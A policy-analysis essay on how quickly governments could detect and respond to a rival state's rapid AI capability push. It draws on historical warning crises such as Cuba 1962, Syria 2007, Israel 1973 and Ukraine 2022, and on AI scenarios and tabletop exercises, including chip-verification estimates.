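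How much evidence a government should wait for depends on how harmful it would be to miss a dash or to act on a false alarm. If it thinks that missing a dash would be ruinous, it may act on one or two signs, which is part of the incentive to strike early. It could start with milder steps, such as demanding an explanation, and keep sabotage for later. A demand does little harm if the alarm is false, but it also gives a rival that really is dashing a reason to hurry.

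Real signs would also be less informative than the table assumes, because they tend to occur together. A big product launch could slow customer service, push a company to rent more chips and keep its researchers quiet. Because all three signs could have the same innocent cause, seeing them together is little more evidence of a dash than seeing one. A developer that expected scrutiny would also have a strong reason to make its dash look like a product launch.

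One more specific sign would help more than several additional vague ones. Suppose analysts could see records of how a developer uses its chips, and a suspicious pattern appeared in 80% of dashes but only 1% of ordinary quarters. Seeing that pattern would raise their estimate of the chance of a dash from 1% to 45%. A second, independent sign that was equally specific would raise it to 98% after six weeks, compared with twelve weeks for four of the vaguer signs.

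## Past crises in which leaders acted on a warning

The six-week response in the earlier examples is an assumption, but it can be compared with how long governments took to act in past crises. In 1962, the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba 13 days after American analysts identified them. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007 about six months after obtaining the evidence that identified it. When Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, governments had been arguing about Iran's intentions for more than twenty years.

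### Cuba, 1962

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, decided in the spring of 1962 to station nuclear missiles in Cuba, within range of the United States. *Soviet Deception in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hansen 2002) dates his approval of the detailed plan to 7 July and the arrival of the first missiles to 8 September, though *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh 1998) dates the first delivery a week later. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missiles on 14 October, and analysts recognised them the next day, 100 days after Khrushchev approved the plan.

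Weaker signs had appeared long before that. On 10 August the CIA's director, John McCone, dictated a memo telling President Kennedy that he believed nuclear missiles were coming. His subordinates objected that he had no hard evidence. On 29 August a U-2 found anti-aircraft missiles at eight sites. McCone thought they were there to stop American planes from seeing something more important, but Moscow had sent the same missiles to other allies, so most officials took them for ordinary military aid. On 19 September the intelligence agencies formally concluded that nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy as they understood it.

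Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, dates the first credible report of possible missiles from a human source to 21 September. But it arrived among many exaggerated and invented stories, and Hansen describes how Cuban intelligence exploited this to hide the truth by leaking it through a source the CIA distrusted. It had intercepted some 17,000 letters from Cubans that mentioned the Soviet troops and missiles, and in late September it let them go through to Miami. The CIA ignored them, as Havana had expected.

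Photographs would have settled the question, but the White House had restricted the flights that could take them. *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles* (Holland, 2005) describes how this happened. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and another was lost over China on 9 September. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared that losing one over Cuba would cause an uproar at home and abroad. On 10 September, officials accepted his proposal to replace a planned flight across the island with four more cautious ones. Two would stay over international waters, and two would cross only small parts of central and eastern Cuba. The CIA also called off flights when forecasters expected clouds over more than a quarter of the sky, and this was hurricane season. The four flights were not finished until 7 October, and none covered the western interior, where the missiles were.

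Recognisable missile equipment had reached the first site, near San Cristóbal, by 17 or 18 September, so a U-2 might have found it about four weeks sooner. McCone protested against the restrictions on 4 October, but officials took five more days to approve a single flight over western Cuba. Bad weather and the need to train a pilot delayed the flight another five days. The plane then took 928 photographs in six minutes. Officials had reason to be cautious, since one analysis put the chance of losing a U-2 over Cuba at one in six, but their caution caused far more delay than taking or analysing the photographs did.

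The film reached the analysts on the morning of 15 October, and they identified the missiles before four that afternoon. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, heard that evening but waited until 8:45 on the morning of 16 October to tell Kennedy, partly because a hurried night meeting might have given the secret away. Kennedy and his advisers spent most of the next six days arguing over air strikes, an invasion and a blockade. By the evening of 18 October most of them favoured a blockade, but they were divided again during that night's meeting. According to the Office of the Historian's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, Kennedy announced a naval "quarantine" of Cuba on 22 October and Khrushchev announced the missiles' withdrawal on the 28th.

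Kennedy could decide in six days partly because the armed forces had been preparing for two months, without proof that there were missiles in Cuba. On 23 August he had ordered contingency plans in case the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles there. The Air Force began planning an air attack on 7 September and aimed to be ready by 20 October. On 1 October Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told the Atlantic commander to prepare for a blockade.

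It is hard to say how much time Kennedy had left. On 16 October his advisers heard that the missiles could be fully operational within two weeks, though one might be ready much sooner. Two days later a joint intelligence report said the medium-range missiles could probably be launched within 18 hours. The CIA's *Khrushchev's Miscalculated Risk* (1964) estimated that the Soviets would have finished the medium-range sites around mid-November and the three known longer-range ones around mid-December. It could not establish whether any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba. Hansen writes that a ship brought the first warheads on 4 October, ten days before the U-2 flight.

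If the deadline was the moment the first nuclear missile in Cuba became usable, Kennedy may already have missed it when he announced the quarantine. He succeeded anyway because Khrushchev could still ship the missiles home, and because Kennedy offered two things in return: a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Raymond Garthoff, a historian of the Cuban missile crisis, argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would not have changed Kennedy's situation. Holland replies that what would have happened if Kennedy had found out later matters more. After another week or ten days, Kennedy would have received the first photographs along with a judgement that some missiles were ready to launch, and he might have had to accept worse terms. Both could be right, because extra warning helps little when a government already has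 enough, but being a week short could be disastrous.

### Syria, 2007

Syria's reactor took much longer to identify. *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) says that construction probably began in 2001, with North Korean help. By 2003, U.S. agencies judged that contacts between Syria and North Korea were probably nuclear-related, but they did not know where the work was. In 2005 they learned which region to search, and satellite images revealed a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates. Its builders had hidden the distinctive shape of the reactor hall behind thin outer walls and a false roof, and none of the power lines, ventilation or cooling equipment that might have identified it was visible from above.

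Photographs taken inside and outside the building settled the matter in the spring of 2007. The officials would not say how they had obtained the photographs. *The Silent Strike* (Makovsky, 2012) describes an Israeli raid in the first days of March, in which agents took less than an hour to copy secret information from a computer at the Vienna home of Syria's atomic energy chief. American analysts compared dozens of ground photographs with satellite images and found that the windows, doors and other openings matched.

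Meir Dagan, the head of Israel's Mossad intelligence service, took evidence of the Syrian reactor to the White House. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) dates the visit to April, while Elliott Abrams, an adviser to President George W. Bush, puts it in May. According to a digest of Abrams's account, *Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, the reactor was then only a few months from operating.

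The American agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor. They also believed that Syria meant it for weapons, since they could think of no other use for it. But they had low confidence in that judgment because they had little direct evidence, and had found neither a plant for extracting plutonium nor any work on a bomb. A leader who had to justify a war could easily take "low confidence" to mean that the agencies doubted the reactor was for weapons.

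At a White House meeting on 17 June, only Vice President Dick Cheney wanted the United States to bomb the reactor, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Assad has no atomic bomb*. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice proposed informing the IAEA, demanding immediate inspections and going to the UN Security Council if Syria refused. Bush agreed with her and called the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, on 13 July. The Times of Israel's *Olmert struck Syrian nuclear reactor in 2007 immediately after Bush refused* cites a television report that Olmert ordered the strike at once. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 6 September, 55 days after the call.

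Israel and the United States had the same evidence but different stakes. Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence. If missing a real threat would be k times as harmful as attacking a false one, a government minimises its expected loss by attacking whenever the chance that the threat is real exceeds 1/(k + 1). If k is 10, a 10% chance is enough. If k is 0.5, meaning a mistaken attack is twice as harmful as a missed threat, the chance must exceed 67%. These values are illustrative, but they show how the same evidence could justify an attack by Israel and not by the United States.

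The Brookings article argues that the Bush administration's exaggerated claims about Iraqi weapons had left the intelligence agencies unwilling to support another big military operation based mainly on intelligence. Some people who were there do not accept the published accounts of the debate. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat*, called the journalist Bob Woodward's version "revisionist and misleading".

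By early August Syria had finished all the work visible from outside, and the reactor could have started at any time, though it probably needed weeks or months of testing. Bombing a reactor that has already run can spread radioactive material, so an air strike had a fairly clear deadline, and Rice's plan might well have run past it. But starting the reactor would not have given Syria a bomb, because it still had to produce and extract the plutonium. The United States therefore had more time to stop the weapons programme than Israel had to destroy the reactor without risking contamination.

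Neither government publicised the strike at first. The American officials said they had kept quiet until April 2008 because publicity might have pushed Syria to retaliate. By then, Syria had demolished what was left of the building and covered the site.

### Iran, to June 2025

Iran's main enrichment programme was publicly known by 2025, and inspectors had measured its uranium for years, but governments disputed whether Iran intended to build a bomb. At the 2008 briefing on Syria, an intelligence official complained that the press had misunderstood an American estimate on Iran. The official said Iran had halted its secret work on designing a warhead but was still enriching uranium and developing missiles. Iran's nuclear archive, which Israel obtained in 2018, confirmed earlier evidence of weapons work, according to The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Led to the Strike Against Iran’s Nuclear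 Project?*.

By 2025 Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a level with no civilian use, according to IAEA figures reported in Monash Lens' *Israel’s attack on Iran* (2025). That was enough for nine warheads. Israel believed that Iranian scientists had also resumed weapons research. Until Israel attacked, American analysts had not concluded that Iran's leaders had decided to build a weapon, according to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*.

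CIA director John Ratcliffe thought Iran's lack of a decision to build a bomb mattered less than it seemed. Just Security's *Why War?* recounts that he told senators on 17 June, after the attack had begun, that Iran was like a football team that had marched 99 yards. If the last step is short, a government that waits for evidence that a rival has decided to take it may have no time left to respond. A state watching a rival's laboratories automate their research would be in much the same position. It could know a lot about their chips and models and still disagree with its allies about whether a dash had begun.

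No single date marks Israel's decision. Its forces were already planning an attack in early 2012. PBA's *Remaking the Middle East* describes the cabinet and intelligence agencies as divided at that time. Israel Hayom's *The untold story of the Iran war* (2025) reports that the military had come to expect that a strike would delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and lead to war with Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. By mid-2023 Israel had identified hundreds of possible targets, according to The Jerusalem Post.

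Israel's chances of a successful strike improved in October 2024, when it badly damaged Iran's air defences, having also weakened Hezbollah. The Jerusalem Post reports that Israel now believed it could hit the nuclear sites almost at will, yet held back. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered general preparations, and in late November military planners began working out how to attack. He presented the plan to President Trump in February 2025, according to BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War*. By March, Israeli officials had decided to strike by June at the latest, with or without the Americans. The attack began on 13 June, and the United States joined it on 22 June.

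The date depended partly on Israel's own chances of success. NDTV's *Netanyahu planned Iran strike months before bringing in Trump* says that officials worried Iran would soon rebuild its air defences. A threatened state that expects an attack to become harder may therefore act well before its rival is close to succeeding. Similarly, a government might strike when its rival starts to harden or disperse its data centres, even if it sees no sign of an AI dash.

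Official estimates of the damage varied widely. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by months. In July 2025 Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell put the delay at one to two years, probably closer to two. Even the higher estimate is in line with the modest benefit Israel's military had once expected.

The fighting resumed on 28 February 2026, about eight and a half months after Israel's first strikes. Trump ordered an air campaign against Iran's leadership and military that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The gap between the campaigns doesn't measure how long the 2025 strikes delayed a bomb, because the new campaign had broader aims. Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* reports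 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested revenge was one motive. Still, a government planning a single strike to buy time should allow for the possibility of another war within a year.

### The three timelines compared

| Step | Cuba | Syria | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity begins | 7 July 1962, Khrushchev approves the plan | 2001, construction probably begins | Enrichment known for over two decades |
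| Early signs | August, suspicious shipments and anti-aircraft missiles | 2003, probable nuclear contacts; 2005, the region | Long-running reports of weapons research |
| Confirmed identification | 15 October | Spring 2007 | Capability measured, intent disputed |
| Leaders told | 16 October | April or May, White House briefed | Regularly, over many years |
| Decision | By 22 October | July: diplomacy in Washington, a strike in Jerusalem | By March 2025 |
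| Action | Quarantine announced 22 October | Air strike 6 September | Air strikes from 13 June 2025 |
| Effect | 28 October, Khrushchev agrees to withdraw | Reactor destroyed the same day | Delay of months to two years |
| Start to identification | 100 days | About 6 years | No agreed date |
| Identification to action | 7 days | Up to 6 months | About 3 months from the March decision |

In Cuba and Syria, detection took far longer than everything that followed. A three-month dash that began on the day Khrushchev approved his plan would have ended on 7 October, a week before the U-2 flight that photographed the missiles, so Kennedy's quick decision would have made no difference.

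The earlier formula also gives the chance of stopping a dash for each response time, if the mean detection delay is six months. A government that responded in 13 days, as the United States did over Cuba, would stop a three-month dash 35% of the time, compared with 22% for one that took six weeks. A government that took six months, as Israel did over Syria, would never stop a three-month dash. It would stop a twelve-month dash 63% of the time, compared with 85% for a government that responded in 13 days.

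### Why there was time to act

All three programmes needed large physical facilities, and damaging or removing them set each programme back. The Syrian reactor was a single building, and Syria couldn't quickly build another in secret. Khrushchev could hide missiles in ships' holds, but the launch sites were in the open, and the CIA found that his forces had made no effort to camouflage the missiles there before the crisis. AI data centres are also large and fixed, though a state can copy a model trained there to other sites.

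The responding governments also had time. Syria spent about six years on a reactor that would have needed still longer to yield a bomb's worth of plutonium. In that time, the agencies learned of the project in 2003, searched the right region in 2005 and identified the building in 2007. Two-year gaps between findings would be too long against a dash that lasted a few months.

Existing plans also helped, most clearly in the Cuban missile crisis, when the Air Force had started preparing five weeks before the photographs. Israel had its lists of Iranian targets two years before it used them. But leaders with plans still had to decide when to act. Israel held back in late 2024 even though it believed it could destroy the nuclear sites, and Bush chose not to use the military options he had for Syria.

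Superior force also mattered. According to the CIA study, Khrushchev faced overwhelming American conventional forces around Cuba, backed by clear nuclear superiority. Neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so Cuba was the only one of the three crises between nuclear powers, and it ended with a bargain instead of an air strike. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither would have the kind of advantage near the other's data centres that the United States had around Cuba.

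### Successes are a biased sample

These cases are well documented because leaders acted and later had reason to talk about it, so they are a poor basis for estimating how quickly governments respond on average. Suppose governments' response times are spread evenly over whole months from one to twelve, and each government has six months to act. Those that act in time take 3.5 months on average, while the average for all governments is 6.5 months. A history that included only the successes would make governments look almost twice as fast as they are.

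Detection times have a similar bias. A secret programme that nobody ever found has no detection date, so it can't lengthen the average. Cases in which leaders ignored a false alarm also usually leave little record, although ignoring it can be the right decision. In Syria, the interior photographs came from a source that might never have become available. Without them, American analysts would still have had a satellite picture of an unexplained building.

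Participants also have reasons to make their handling of a crisis look better than it was. After the Cuban crisis, the Kennedy administration concealed the gap in its U-2 coverage and claimed that it had found the missiles as early as it reasonably could. McCone, who had argued for more flights, went along with this account in testimony to Congress. Holland could not establish the full sequence of events until 2005, after the government had declassified the records.

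## Past crises in which warning did not bring timely action

King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister eleven days before Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, but Israel's leaders did not fully believe the warnings they had received until the morning of the attack. More than four months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American officials told President Biden that it was planning to. The American government believed the warning, but several allies did not, and the United States had ruled out fighting Russia over Ukraine.

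### Who fails when a warning fails

The best-known account of such failures is Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*. Before Japan attacked in December 1941, the United States had intelligence that Pearl Harbor was a possible target. But as History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* explains, other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines. Analysts could not separate the important reports from a mass of incomplete and conflicting data, which Wohlstetter called "noise". Earlier false alarms had made the country less alert, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

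Wohlstetter saw this as a problem for decision-makers as well as analysts. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes her later remark that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision". The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in the foreword to her book that people can't rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late.

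In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that major failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He doubts that reorganising intelligence agencies would help much, and argues that remedies such as appointing a devil's advocate or always analysing the worst case either take more time than leaders have or create new problems. In *Surprise Attack* (1982), he gives the example of Stalin, who had abundant warning of the German invasion of 1941 but thought he could prevent it by avoiding "provocative" defensive measures.

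Cynthia Grabo, who worked on strategic warning for the US government for about thirty years, finds more fault with the analysis. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened version of a classified textbook from the 1970s, she writes that most failures come from poor or incomplete analysis of information the agencies already have. In a crisis, senior people give opinions without having seen critical evidence, and a minority in each agency is often closer to the truth than the majority. Analysts also word their warnings so cautiously that a leader who misses one may not be at fault. Her main remedy is to employ specialists who only look for signs of attack and go back over months of reports to find them.

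The two agree on more than this suggests, since Grabo also counts a warning as a failure if nobody acts on it. Her main example is China's entry into the Korean War. On 3 October 1950, Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador that they would intervene if American and UN forces crossed into North Korea. The Americans first detected Chinese troops in Korea on about 26 October, and on 15 November an interagency committee gave a fairly clear warning of a major intervention. Nobody halted the American advance or prepared defences, and the Chinese launched a massive offensive on 26 November. Grabo thinks one staff officer could have changed the outcome by convincing the commander, General MacArthur.

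Grabo and Betts differ on what a government should fix. If Grabo is right, more and better analysts would speed up the response to a suspected AI dash, whereas Betts's view implies that extra analysts would make little difference unless leaders had already decided what evidence they would act on.

### True warnings that look false

Attackers often change their dates. Grabo's article on timing, *Strategic Warning*, cites a study of 162 planned attacks, of which about 44% started late and 5% early. Even a source who reports the planned date correctly will therefore often seem to be wrong.

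From November 1939, the German officer Hans Oster told the Dutch about nearly every date Hitler set for attacking Western Europe. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, but the Dutch did not put their forces on alert.

Some of this loss of trust is rational. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a source is genuine. In the historical data, the date given by a genuine source passes without an attack 44% of the time, because the enemy has postponed. Assume that a useless source's date passes without an attack 95% of the time. After one missed date, the government should be about 65% sure that the source is genuine, after two 46%, and after three 28%. The 80% is also an assumption. A source that also reports the postponements should keep its credibility. Oster did report them, which makes the Dutch reaction harder to defend.

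Analysts can also stop repeating a warning they still believe. In the autumn of 1969, American analysts forecast a North Vietnamese offensive in Laos for eight weeks running, then dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it. They renewed it in mid-January, and the offensive came a month later. A source inside an AI laboratory would face the same problem, because training runs and product launches also get delayed.

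### Israel, 1973

Israel's military intelligence relied on a firm belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the concept". It had once been accurate, but by late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight a limited war without those weapons.

In the spring of 1973, reports suggested that Egypt would attack in May. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, took them seriously and ordered an alert, which by the usual estimate cost about $10 million. Military intelligence thought war unlikely, and Egypt did not attack. According to Betts, Elazar then lost credibility in arguments with intelligence officers, so he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. The Israeli command rated an attack less likely in October than it had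 in May.

An alert can also look mistaken because it worked. Betts cites the historian Avi Shlaim's point that a correct prediction may lead the enemy to call off an attack, and the cancellation then discredits the people who predicted it.

| Date in 1973 | What Israel learned | What Israelis did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | Hussein tells Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces are in position to attack, and that he expects Egypt to cooperate | The army sends more tanks to the Golan Heights, facing Syria, but calls up no reserves |
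| 1 October | Egypt begins a large exercise near the Suez Canal, and a junior intelligence officer writes that it may be cover for an attack | The officer's superior does not pass the report on |
| 3 October | Both enemy armies are unusually strong near the front lines | Meir consults ministers and officers, and military intelligence again calls war unlikely |
| 4–5 October | Soviet advisers' families leave Egypt and Syria, and aerial photographs show an unprecedented build-up along the canal | On the 5th, the regular army goes on its highest alert, still without a general call-up |
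| 6 October, about 4 am | The head of the Mossad reports from London that a senior Egyptian source expects war that day, at sunset | At about 9 am, Meir approves a large call-up but rejects a first strike |
| 6 October, about 2 pm | Egypt and Syria attack | Reservists are still on their way to their units |

Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and the army's plans assumed at least 48 hours' notice to call them up. To give that much notice, Meir would have had to decide by the afternoon of 4 October, before analysts had studied the photographs. The final warning left about ten hours, and Israel's leaders spent half of that time deciding how many reservists to call up. Elazar wanted full mobilisation and a first strike, while the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, wanted a smaller call-up. Meir ruled out a first strike because she feared that Israel would look like the aggressor and lose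 American support.

Israel's official inquiry recommended removing Elazar and the head of military intelligence, but it cleared Meir and Dayan. Betts argues that people disregarded signs of war because they contradicted finished assessments. If so, the analysts who wrote the assessments and the leaders who relied on them could share the blame. American analysts did no better. Batchelder's *Combating Surprise* quotes a review in which the US intelligence agencies called their own analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong".

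### Ukraine, 2021–2022

Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced in April that it was withdrawing them. When troops gathered again in the autumn, the spring buildup had already caused alarm without leading to war.

In October 2021, American intelligence agencies told President Biden they had concluded that Vladimir Putin was planning a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the end of that month, Biden shared the assessment with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome. In early November, CIA director William Burns travelled to Moscow to tell the Russians what the United States knew, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken warned Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO members in mid-November.

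The American government then began to make its intelligence public. On 3 December, the *Washington Post* reported officials' estimate that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops as soon as early 2022. In January and February, American and British officials revealed what they said were Russian plans to stage a pretext for war and to install a friendly government in Kyiv. On 11 February, the White House said that an invasion could begin any day. Several newspapers named 16 February as the likely date, but no invasion came that day. On 18 February, Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia attacked on 24 February, about 20 weeks after the October briefing.

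French and German officials had seen the same build-up, but many of them thought Putin was bargaining, because an invasion would do Russia so much harm. They were right about the harm but wrong to think it would deter him, much the same mistake American planners had made about Japan in 1941. Some Europeans also distrusted the American warnings because they remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv on the morning of the attack and had to leave by road.

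Zelensky had a different reason for caution. In January he complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting Ukraine's economy, and he later said that warning the public earlier would have cost the country $7 billion a month. Ukraine called up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion and ordered general mobilisation after it began, though its forces moved some aircraft and air defences shortly beforehand.

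A government that needed six weeks to respond could have done so three times in those 20 weeks. By December, Putin could hardly have doubted that his rivals had detected his preparations. But on 8 December Biden had said he was not considering sending American troops to Ukraine. The main threat was economic sanctions, and Russia's leaders seem to have expected a quick victory. Many American officials had judged Putin's intentions correctly but misjudged the two armies. They also expected Kyiv to fall within days, which made some of them reluctant to send heavier weapons.

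The warning still gave the United States and Britain time to send anti-tank missiles, weakened Russia's pretexts in advance, and let Western governments agree on severe sanctions within days of the invasion of Ukraine. Help of this kind would probably come too late against an AI dash. Even a government that detected a dash early would need a response that could stop the dash and that the government was willing to use.

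Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging a warning separately on the quality of the analysis, how well it reached decision-makers, and how receptive they were. By these criteria, the American warning of 2022 did well on the first two and unevenly on the third, since Washington and London accepted it while Paris, Berlin and Kyiv largely did not. In 1973, Israel did badly on all three until the last morning. The junior officer's analysis was good, but his superior did not pass it on.

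### Which delays a suspected dash would share

Fixed beliefs would delay a response to a dash at least as much as they delayed Israel's response in 1973. In 1973 and 2022, those beliefs were about what a rival would think worth doing. With AI, they would also be about what was technically possible, like the belief before DeepSeek-R1 that chips gave a decisive advantage. Such a belief can go out of date without any visible event, as Israel's did when Sadat changed his mind. The speed-up that METR reported at Anthropic surprised AI forecasters, whose beliefs had gone out of date in the same way.

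False alarms about AI would cost less money than Israel's did about Egypt, because preparing a cyberattack doesn't take reservists away from their jobs. A government could therefore afford more of them, as long as it stopped at preparation. They would damage credibility just as much, and there might be more of them, because every big training run or data centre could set one off. Officials would also have the same incentive to ignore warnings about AI as warnings about armies. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, an official who acts on a false warning suffers visible, personal consequences, while the blame for ignoring a true one spreads across the whole system.

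Leaders may fear provoking a rival by preparing to act or by acting. Calling up an army is public and can look like preparation for an attack, whereas a state can prepare sabotage in secret. But leaders would still have to consider how a nuclear-armed rival would react to the sabotage, so they would have at least as much reason to hesitate as Meir did.

Evidence of a dash would also be easier to dispute. In early 2022, anyone could look at commercial satellite pictures of Russian troops and field hospitals, and observers disagreed about what Putin meant to do with them. In an AI dash, they might disagree about both the capability and the intent. The strongest evidence could come from a source inside the laboratory, and a government that published it might lose the source.

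A government could carry out sabotage alone, but sanctions require many countries, so it would first have to persuade its allies. The United States spent nearly four months trying to convince its allies that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and some believed it only when the invasion began. A three-month dash would have ended before then. A government that wanted allied support against a short dash would have to agree with its allies beforehand on what evidence would be enough.

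Other delays are specific to armies. AI has no direct equivalent of the 48 hours Israel needed to call up its reserves, or of the bad weather and muddy roads that postpone offensives. But Grabo's point about the final days before an attack also applies to AI. Large troop movements take weeks and are hard to hide, while the last orders leave little trace, so a rival may see fewer signs as the attack gets closer. Similarly, building a data centre is conspicuous, but reassigning its chips is not.

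The quiet period before an AI capability dash could last longer than the one before an invasion. American analysts were most inclined to expect a Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia at the beginning of August 1968, when the troops seemed to be in place. The build-up continued, but their concern had faded by the time the invasion came on the night of 20 August, less than three weeks later. Keeping an army at a border is expensive, but a data centre earns money in the meantime, so a state could stay ready to dash for years, longer than any government could keep its leaders on alert.

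Israel and Ukraine also had a chance to recover. Israel's reserves reached both fronts within days, and its forces had crossed the Suez Canal before the fighting ended later that month. Ukraine held Kyiv. A state whose rival had completed a dash might not get that chance. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, Langan-Riekhof and Lin (2026) warn more generally that once new technologies are in use, it may be too late to shape how people apply them or prepare for the effects.

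### The missing figures on decision times

There seems to be no systematic study of how long governments take to decide after a first warning. Ikani notes that researchers have concentrated on isolated cases of failure. Those cases alone make governments look slower than they are.

The closest thing to the missing study is Brecher and Wilkenfeld's (2003) database, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*. It records when a state's leaders perceived the event that set off a crisis, when they made their main response, and the time between the two. The current release, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises and 1,131 participants up to 2021.

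The database starts timing a crisis too late to measure the whole delay. It counts a state as being in crisis only once its top leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. For Israel in 1973, the crisis would probably start in the last day or so before the attack rather than on 25 September, so the database would miss most of the eleven days in which Israel could have acted. False warnings that leaders never believed would not appear at all. The records could still help estimate how long governments take to act once convinced, but that is only the last part of the response time.

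## Exercises, scenarios and expert estimates

No government has yet had to decide whether a rival was making an AI dash, so people have studied the question through tabletop exercises, in which players act as presidents, generals or company heads and work through an invented crisis in an afternoon. Others have written detailed scenarios or made numerical guesses.

### Sabotage that slows but does not stop

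Abecassis, in MIRI's essay, describes two exercises, Superintelligence Rising and one that shares its name with the AI 2027 scenario. The American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Usually both projects slowed down but neither stopped, and the standoff was fairly stable. As of April 2025, he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample and gives no figures for how long the teams took to notice anything or to react.

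Mutual sabotage would delay both states' projects but might not change which finishes first. Suppose one state is 12 months from a decisive capability and its rival is 15 months away. If sabotage halves the speed of both projects, they need 24 and 30 months. The leader still finishes first, and its lead grows from three months to six. Both sides gain a year to negotiate, but sabotage reverses the order only if it slows the leader much more than the rival.

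The referee of an exercise decides how much damage an attack does. A referee who shared Abecassis's doubts about sabotage would rule that it only slows a project, and the result would then seem to confirm those doubts. The players' choices are probably better evidence than the damage. They were willing to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival, which governments have not visibly done over AI. Either the players were bolder than real leaders, or real leaders don't yet think the danger is close enough to justify sabotage.

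### Theft, decision and takeoff in AI 2027

The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company and the fictional Chinese company chasing it. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the American company's best model. The company's monitoring detects the unusual transfer, and its leaders tell the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer in retaliation, but China has already moved much of its computing to a well-protected site, and the attacks do little damage.

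Takeoff begins at about the same time. By March the American company has an AI that programs better than any person, and by September it has one that outdoes the best human AI researchers. A leak to the press in October forces a decision on whether to slow down. In the version where the company does not slow down, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year, about nine months after automated coding.

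The scenario therefore puts the theft before most of the takeoff and the biggest decision near its end. The takeoff dates come from the group's forecasts, so they share the weaknesses of its takeoff models. The other intervals, such as how soon the company notices the theft and how long the president takes to retaliate, are storytelling choices rather than calculations. China has almost no detection delay because its leaders already know how important the stolen model is.

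Kokotajlo still thinks this last part is realistic. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated every American AI company, though he admits that little about this is public. If he is right, China would get much earlier warning of an American dash than the United States would get of a Chinese one.

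According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), the group judged in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace its scenario predicted. That is a good record for a forecast of AI progress, but it does not test the scenario's intervals for theft, retaliation and decision, which fall in 2027. The scenario and the exercises also do not independently support each other, because the scenario's writers drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

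### How many chips could stay hidden

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause training. Research resumes in 2030 under close supervision, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of about 2030. Because neither government trusts the other, *Plan A* estimates how much a government determined to cheat could hide.

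The search starts with sales records. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800, a number well below what satellites can reliably find. Hamamoto reports that about 1% of the computing sold remains untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners had retired the chips. Satellite images later locate half of this untraced computing, and both governments offer money and amnesty for information about the rest.

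Estimates of the hidden share vary. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not listed as an author, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, gives a range instead. It assumes that China starts competently diverting chips a year before the deal, and that the United States enforces the deal competently.

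| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
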